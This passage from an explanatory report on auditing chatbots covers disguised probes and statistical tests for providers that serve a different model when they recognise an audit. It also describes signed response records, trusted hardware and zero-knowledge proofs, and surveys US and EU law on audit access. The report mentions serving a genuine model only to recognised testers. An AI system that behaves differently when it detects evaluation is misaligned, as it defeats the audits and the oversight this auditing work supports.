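The theory suggests that auditors should disguise their questions and collect answers in more than one way. The simplest step is to write prompts that look like ordinary use. Asking for a random number 50 times or posing a famous benchmark question is conspicuous. Asking when a minor museum opened, as part of a request for help with a travel plan, is much less so. But the added text can affect the answer, so the auditor has to calibrate the whole message on the reference first.

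Keeping the prompts secret conflicts with the earlier advice to publish the analysis plan before collecting any answers. The auditor can publish the plan with a cryptographic hash in place of the prompts. The hash is a short code computed from the prompts that would change if anyone altered a word. After the audit, the auditor releases the prompts so that anyone can check that they produce the same code. The next audit needs new prompts because the released ones are public.

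Auditors can also test whether a provider recognizes their probes, much as road tests exposed Volkswagen. They send a set of well-known probes and a set of disguised ones, chosen so that the claimed model answers both equally consistently. Suppose 3 of 100 answers to the well-known probes disagree with the reference, but 18 of 100 answers to the disguised ones do. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand. If the disguised probes are all travel questions, a router that treats such questions differently could also explain the gap, so the auditor should vary the disguises.

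Pooling users also makes the accounts less conspicuous. If 50 people each send five of 250 probes, no single account looks like an auditor's, and the results depend less on any one account's history. But a company could secretly take part. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with an auditor. Its method checks each participant's new results against their past results. If an honest participant samples from a fixed set of questions, their results should vary only by chance. A participant who lies consistently from the beginning might be harder to catch.

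Donated conversations offer the best protection against recognition if people donate chats they had before they heard of the audit, because those chats were not tests when they took place. Since the conversations are hard to compare with one another, an auditor could resend the prompts from research accounts and look for systematic differences between the original and new responses. However, the donors' memory settings or an update between the two dates could also cause such differences. Donations are therefore better for finding suspicious cases than for proving what caused them.

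Unannounced timing helps against a company that prepares for an inspection, but not against software that inspects every message as it arrives. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms in advance, and that critics of a study of Facebook's recommendations found that the algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it. Monitoring that starts long before an announced audit and continues afterwards would reveal such a change.

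Used together, these measures mostly make cheating less profitable, because a company that can't tell auditors from customers has to give the genuine model to many customers too.

### What a cooperating company could prove

A company could attach a signed record to every response, containing the model's exact version and a hash of the message and the answer. The digital signature would show that the company had issued the record and that nobody had altered it since. This would cost very little. The record could still be false, but a company caught in a false statement could not deny having made it. To cover more than the model, the record would also have to list the router's decision, a hash of the hidden instructions and any filter that acted on the answer.

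Trusted hardware provides evidence that doesn't depend on the company's own claims. A sealed area of the processor measures the software and weights loaded into it and issues a certificate, which users can compare with published values. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. With a single request at a time, the delay before the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds and output per second fell by 15 percent. With 64 requests at once, the delay rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, but output per second fell by only 3 percent. The 3 percent figure would matter most to a busy provider, although the largest models run on many processors and could behave differently.

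Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the chatbot company, and outsiders must be able to examine the software. For a closed model, the company could publish a hash of the weights without revealing them. That would prove that the same file answered each time, but someone would still have to confirm that it was the advertised model.

A certificate for the model alone also leaves much of the served system unchecked. If the router sits outside the sealed area, it can send a message elsewhere, and the user will notice only if every response is supposed to carry a certificate. Hidden instructions added before the text reaches the model are part of its input, so the certificate remains valid. An output filter can change the answer undetected unless the certificate includes a hash of the text the model produced.

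Zero-knowledge proofs are a purely mathematical alternative that doesn't require trusting a chip maker. The company commits to a set of weights and then proves, without revealing them, that they produced a given output from a given input. Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation as substantial for large language models, which makes proving every chat message impractical for now. Occasional proofs would take less computation, but someone other than the company would have to pick the messages after the company had answered them. A proof about the model has the same gaps as a hardware certificate in covering routers, instructions and filters.

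Human inspectors would be most useful for examining those parts of the system. Vetted auditors could read routing rules, hidden instructions and classifier thresholds under a confidentiality agreement, so the company would not have to publish them. They could also read internal messages, which are among the few sources of evidence about intent. This requires expert time and secure access, and it exposes the company to some risk of leaks. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the system they saw was the one serving the public, and that it stayed the same after they left. They could check this by looking up a random sample of donated conversations in the company's logs, since the company had no chance to prepare those answers.

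## Legal limits and rights of access

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their systems, so most auditors test chatbots as ordinary customers, often under terms of service that forbid the methods they need. This exposes auditors to four risks.

| Risk | Who can act | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-access law | Prosecutors, or the company in a civil suit | Criminal charges, damages or a court order |
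| Breach of the terms of service | The company | Damages, or an order to stop and delete the data |
| Privacy law | Regulators, or people whose data the auditor holds | Fines, claims or an order to delete the data |
| Account suspension | The company, without going to court | Loss of access, perhaps halfway through the audit |

Suspension is probably the most likely of the four. Prosecution is much less likely, but the fear of it led to some of the most important American cases.

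### Computer-access law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms could count as unauthorized access.

Christian Sandvig, who helped classify the audit designs described earlier, and other researchers sued the government over this in 2016. By 2020 the case was about a plan by Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove to test hiring sites for discrimination by creating fake employers and job seekers. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal trial judge in Washington ruled that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act. This is the ruling whose facts are closest to a sock puppet audit of a chatbot, but a trial court's decision doesn't bind other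 courts. Because the judge found no crime, he didn't decide whether the Constitution protects such research.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not people who misuse parts that are open. By that reasoning, a subscriber does not violate the Act by sending a chatbot strange questions. But the Court did not decide whether a written rule can close part of a computer or only a technical barrier can. An auditor who gets around a technical block, or returns under another name after a ban, is therefore in a weaker legal position than one who only ignores a clause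 in the terms of service.

The company hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling helps auditors who test a chatbot without logging in, but most audits need accounts. A trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping, the automated collection of data from websites.

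The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk further in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms. It gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration can change it.

A recent ruling matters for audits that use volunteers' own accounts. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose AI agent can shop for its user. Amazon sued to keep the agent off its site and at first obtained an order blocking it. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order, holding that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law was likely to fail for the same reason, according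 to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place in September.

How the requests were sent was important. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that they came from the user's browser and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court had ruled against a company that used Facebook members' accounts with the members' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes that decision as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access even when users have shared their passwords. Any access after a cease-and-desist letter is then unauthorized.

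A university server that logs in with volunteers' passwords is riskier than a browser extension that sends an auditor's questions from volunteers' own computers, because the server looks more like Power Ventures and the extension more like Comet. But if the volunteer is the one accessing the chatbot, the volunteer may also carry the legal risk. The headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns users that they might violate hacking law even if their agents can't. Researchers should explain this risk to volunteers before they agree to take part. The Comet ruling is also preliminary, since the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win.

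### What contract law still allows

None of these cases makes a company's terms unenforceable. The terms change often. In 2025, those of the three largest American chatbot companies contained the following rules:

| Company | Automated access | Accounts | Competing use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No one may "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Registration details must be accurate, and users may not get around rate limits | No using answers to develop competing models |
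| Anthropic | No access "through automated or non-human means", except with an API key or permission | Account details must be correct and complete | No developing competing products or training models |
| Google | No automated access that ignores instructions to software on its web pages | "Creating fake accounts or content" is listed as a deceptive use | Limits on using its AI services to develop other models |

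Using a sock puppet account with an invented birth date would break these rules even if the company allows second accounts. Dividing probes among several accounts to avoid a message limit could break them too. An ordinary audit doesn't compete with the company, but training a classifier on thousands of the chatbot's answers, as some identity tests require, comes closer to competing, especially if the auditor's employer also builds models.

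The API is much safer, because companies sell it for automated use. However, Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI warns that it may suspend people who use its API from unsupported countries. An auditor comparing regions should therefore choose supported countries.

A company that sues for breach of contract usually has to show what the breach cost it. This requirement was partly at issue in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The center, a nonprofit, had scraped posts from X for reports on hate speech, and X sought compensation for the loss of advertisers. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit on 25 March 2024 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The judge wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

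The decision makes it harder for a company to use its terms of service to recover business it lost because people believed a critical audit. Civil-liberties groups had argued for this result, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. But it doesn't establish a right to scrape, and a company could still ask a court for the cost of handling the automated traffic or for an order to stop it.

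X appealed. At a hearing around the end of September 2026, one appeals judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The appeal appears to be pending.

Other California trial courts have limited such claims. In January 2024 one held that Meta's terms didn't prevent a data company, Bright Data, from collecting public pages while logged out. In May 2024 X lost a scraping suit it had brought, partly because of copyright law, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported. Both decisions concern public posts, so they offer little protection to someone who has accepted a chatbot's terms and collects answers from inside an account.

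### Two disputes that never reached a court

Two projects that studied Facebook and Instagram ended or lost their access without any judge deciding whether they had broken the law.

Researchers at New York University ran the Ad Observatory, for which thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the university stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which also cut off their access to other Facebook research tools. Facebook said it was protecting privacy as required by its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. An FTC official publicly rejected that explanation and wrote that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

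AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, asked volunteers to install an extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. It found signs that Instagram favored pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told the group that the project broke its terms and European privacy law, because feeds include posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its software deleted such data on arrival. But it ended the project in July, saying it could not risk a lawsuit against a company with Facebook's resources. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

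AlgorithmWatch might well have won, but a good legal argument doesn't help an organization that can't afford to defend itself. The New York researchers' experience shows how much a project can lose when the company it studies also controls its accounts and tools. Chatbot auditors often get their reference answers from the same company's API, so a ban could cut off both the chatbot's answers and the reference answers.

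American courts offer little help to an auditor whose account is banned. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had breached their agreement by canceling its Facebook account, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*. The court relied on Section 230, which protects online services when they act as publishers of other people's content. A chatbot company that bans an auditor isn't clearly acting as a publisher, so this defense might fail. Even then, the company's terms will usually allow it to close accounts.

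### Privacy law

Facebook invoked privacy in both disputes, and privacy is a real concern for auditors who use data donation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for handling personal data and sets stricter conditions for sensitive subjects such as health. Volunteers can consent to sharing their own conversations, but they can't consent for a friend whose medical history appears in them. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by asking volunteers to send standard questions and collecting only those answers, as Wang, Beeghly and colleagues did, and nearly all of it by using sock puppets.

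Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, which can include guesses the company has made about them as well as facts they supplied. California residents have a similar right. Auditors could have a hundred volunteers request their data from OpenAI and check whether the copies include an estimated age. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions with serious consequences, but a company may argue that choosing a model for one message is too minor to qualify.

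### Proposals for a safe harbor

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise outside researchers a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for that work. Longpre and colleagues also suggested that universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, because a company could otherwise approve only friendly researchers. A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), called for standard reports of flaws and for disclosure programs that cover more than security.

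OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Google's terms ban jailbreaking (using prompts to get around safety rules) except by people in its own testing programs. Anthropic invites reports of security flaws and has paid researchers to look for jailbreaks. These measures all focus on security and dangerous outputs. They probably wouldn't protect someone who creates 50 accounts to check whether subscribers get the model they paid for, and a promise not to sue doesn't prevent a company from suspending those accounts.

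Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exception to the law against bypassing digital locks so that they could study bias and other problems in generative AI. The government refused in October 2024, mainly because the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control of their own services rather than from that law.

### Researcher access in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) can require a company to hand over data that an outside test cannot reveal. Its strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with those rules, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services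 Act*.

ChatGPT was the first generative AI service designated under the DSA, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, so Claude and the separate Gemini app had not been designated at that point. Some chatbots fall under the DSA as features of a designated search engine. Stanusch and colleagues give the example of Copilot in Microsoft's Bing.

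It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says it covers information retrieval but not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the boundary is less certain. They note that the designation rests on a count of 159.1 million EU users that includes only people who use ChatGPT's search function, but that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They also argue that the chat function may be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the narrow reading prevails, researchers might learn how ChatGPT chooses its sources but not how it routes messages, such as which model answers one about grief.

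Article 40(4) of the DSA gives vetted researchers access to a company's internal data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. For ChatGPT, this is Ireland's media regulator. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

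Researchers can request several kinds of data that would help an auditor of chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) mentions the results of A/B tests, data used to personalize recommendations, and changelogs of content moderation systems. Such records could show that a company had assigned some accounts to an experiment, or had tightened a classifier on the day refusals rose. The regulation doesn't mention routing logs, but its list of examples is not complete, and researchers can ask for data that isn't in the catalogs companies must publish.

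A company can object if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial interests don't justify an automatic refusal, but they can lead the regulator to impose stricter conditions. For instance, it might require researchers to study the data inside a secure computer system without taking a copy away.

The regulator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide on an application, and can take longer in justified cases. The company can add roughly 17 more weeks if it uses all the time allowed for objections and mediation. An auditor investigating a sudden change should therefore start collecting the chatbot's answers immediately and use the internal data later to explain them.

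The research must also concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights. Unequal treatment by ethnicity and hidden moderation of election questions easily meet this requirement. Giving a cheaper model to users who paid for GPT-6 is harder to fit, although the DSA includes consumer protection among the rights at risk. The researchers would need to argue that the practice affects people on a large scale.

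The system is still largely untested. By 19 May 2026 the regulators had received 49 applications, some about AI features, and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). AlgorithmWatch has since become one of the first to use the new right. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it is investigating whether Google's AI-written summaries take readers away from news sites.

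Article 40(12) of the DSA is open to researchers who have not been vetted, including those at nonprofits, but it covers only publicly accessible data. Such data is much less useful for auditing a chatbot than a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. Researchers could argue that answers to a visitor who hasn't logged in are public. The Commission showed that it will enforce this part of the law when it issued its first DSA fine, against X, partly for obstructing researchers. Neither Article 40(12) nor vetted access allows auditors to open accounts with false details.

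### What the AI Act requires about routing

The EU's AI Act does not generally require a chatbot company to disclose which model answered a message. Its transparency rules require companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. A company could switch users to a weaker model without telling them and still comply with both rules.

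Companies that make general-purpose models must also write technical documentation, provide it to the EU's AI Office on request, and give certain information to businesses that build on the models. These documents might help a regulator investigate a substitution, but consumers have no right to see them. Stanusch and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't address content moderation. They add that the DSA defines moderation as action against material that users provide, so it's uncertain whether its moderation rules apply when a chatbot declines to write an answer.

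### When undisclosed routing may be unlawful

General consumer law is a more promising basis for a complaint. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove intent, which outside tests can almost never establish. Only the FTC can enforce this rule, but most states have similar laws that allow customers to sue, usually only if they can show that they lost money.

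The clearest case would be a company that sells access to a named model and routinely serves a cheaper one under that name. A fallback that the company describes on a help page is harder to challenge. The company could say that customers knew about it, while customers could answer that a sentence in a long technical document doesn't correct a label they see on every reply. The FTC has long held that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. Anthropic's original safeguard for Fable 5, which users could learn about only from the system card, would have raised the question of whether such disclosure is enough.

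EU law also prohibits misleading claims and omissions that affect consumers' choices. Under a separate directive on digital services, a company may make changes during a contract beyond those needed to keep the service working only if the contract gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra and the consumer gets clear notice. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually cancel. These rules suit a permanent switch to a weaker model quite well, but a router that diverts one message in 50 much less well, because the company could argue that the router was part of the service from the start.

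Unofficial resellers may be the hardest services to sue, even though they may be the easiest to accuse, because a customer with excellent fingerprint evidence might have nobody to send a complaint to. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without transparent identity information ran 15 of the 17 services they identified, and that four of the 17 had already shut down.

Discrimination law more often depends on intent, at least in the United States. California's civil rights law applies to online businesses, but a claim of racial discrimination under it generally requires proof that the business meant to discriminate. European rules on goods and services also prohibit indirect discrimination by ethnic origin or sex, unless the company can justify the practice. A chatbot that served speakers of a dialect linked to an ethnic group poorly, as Amazon's Rufus did, would therefore be easier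 to challenge in Europe. The European rules don't cover age, so moving an adult to the version for teenagers would not violate them.

Legislators wrote most of these rules for ordinary goods and services, and it's hard to predict how a court would apply them to software that may route each message to a different model.

### Choices that reduce the risk

The following suggestions are not legal advice. Anyone planning a large audit should consult a lawyer in their own country before collecting data. University researchers should also consult their ethics board and find out whether the university would defend them if a company sued.

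Auditors should use the API for every question that can be tested that way, and run only as many tests on the app as they need for a statistically reliable result. Typing probes by hand avoids most rules on automation and is practical when the auditor only needs to detect a large difference. If an audit requires many accounts, recruiting 50 volunteers who use their real accounts is less of a legal problem than creating accounts for 50 invented people.

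Volunteers should know that the company might suspend their accounts. Sending the questions from their own computers is safer than giving researchers their passwords. They should also be able to remove private details before sharing anything.

An auditor who receives a cease-and-desist letter should stop and get legal help before sending another message, because the letter can turn a dispute about terms of service into one about unauthorized access. Getting around a block or ban carries a similar risk. Researchers who think the public interest justifies using false account details should make that decision with a lawyer and record why a less risky design would not work.

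Auditors should keep research accounts separate from the accounts that people need for their jobs, and copy the answers to independent storage every day. A suspended user may lose access to the conversation history, which could be the only evidence of what the chatbot wrote.
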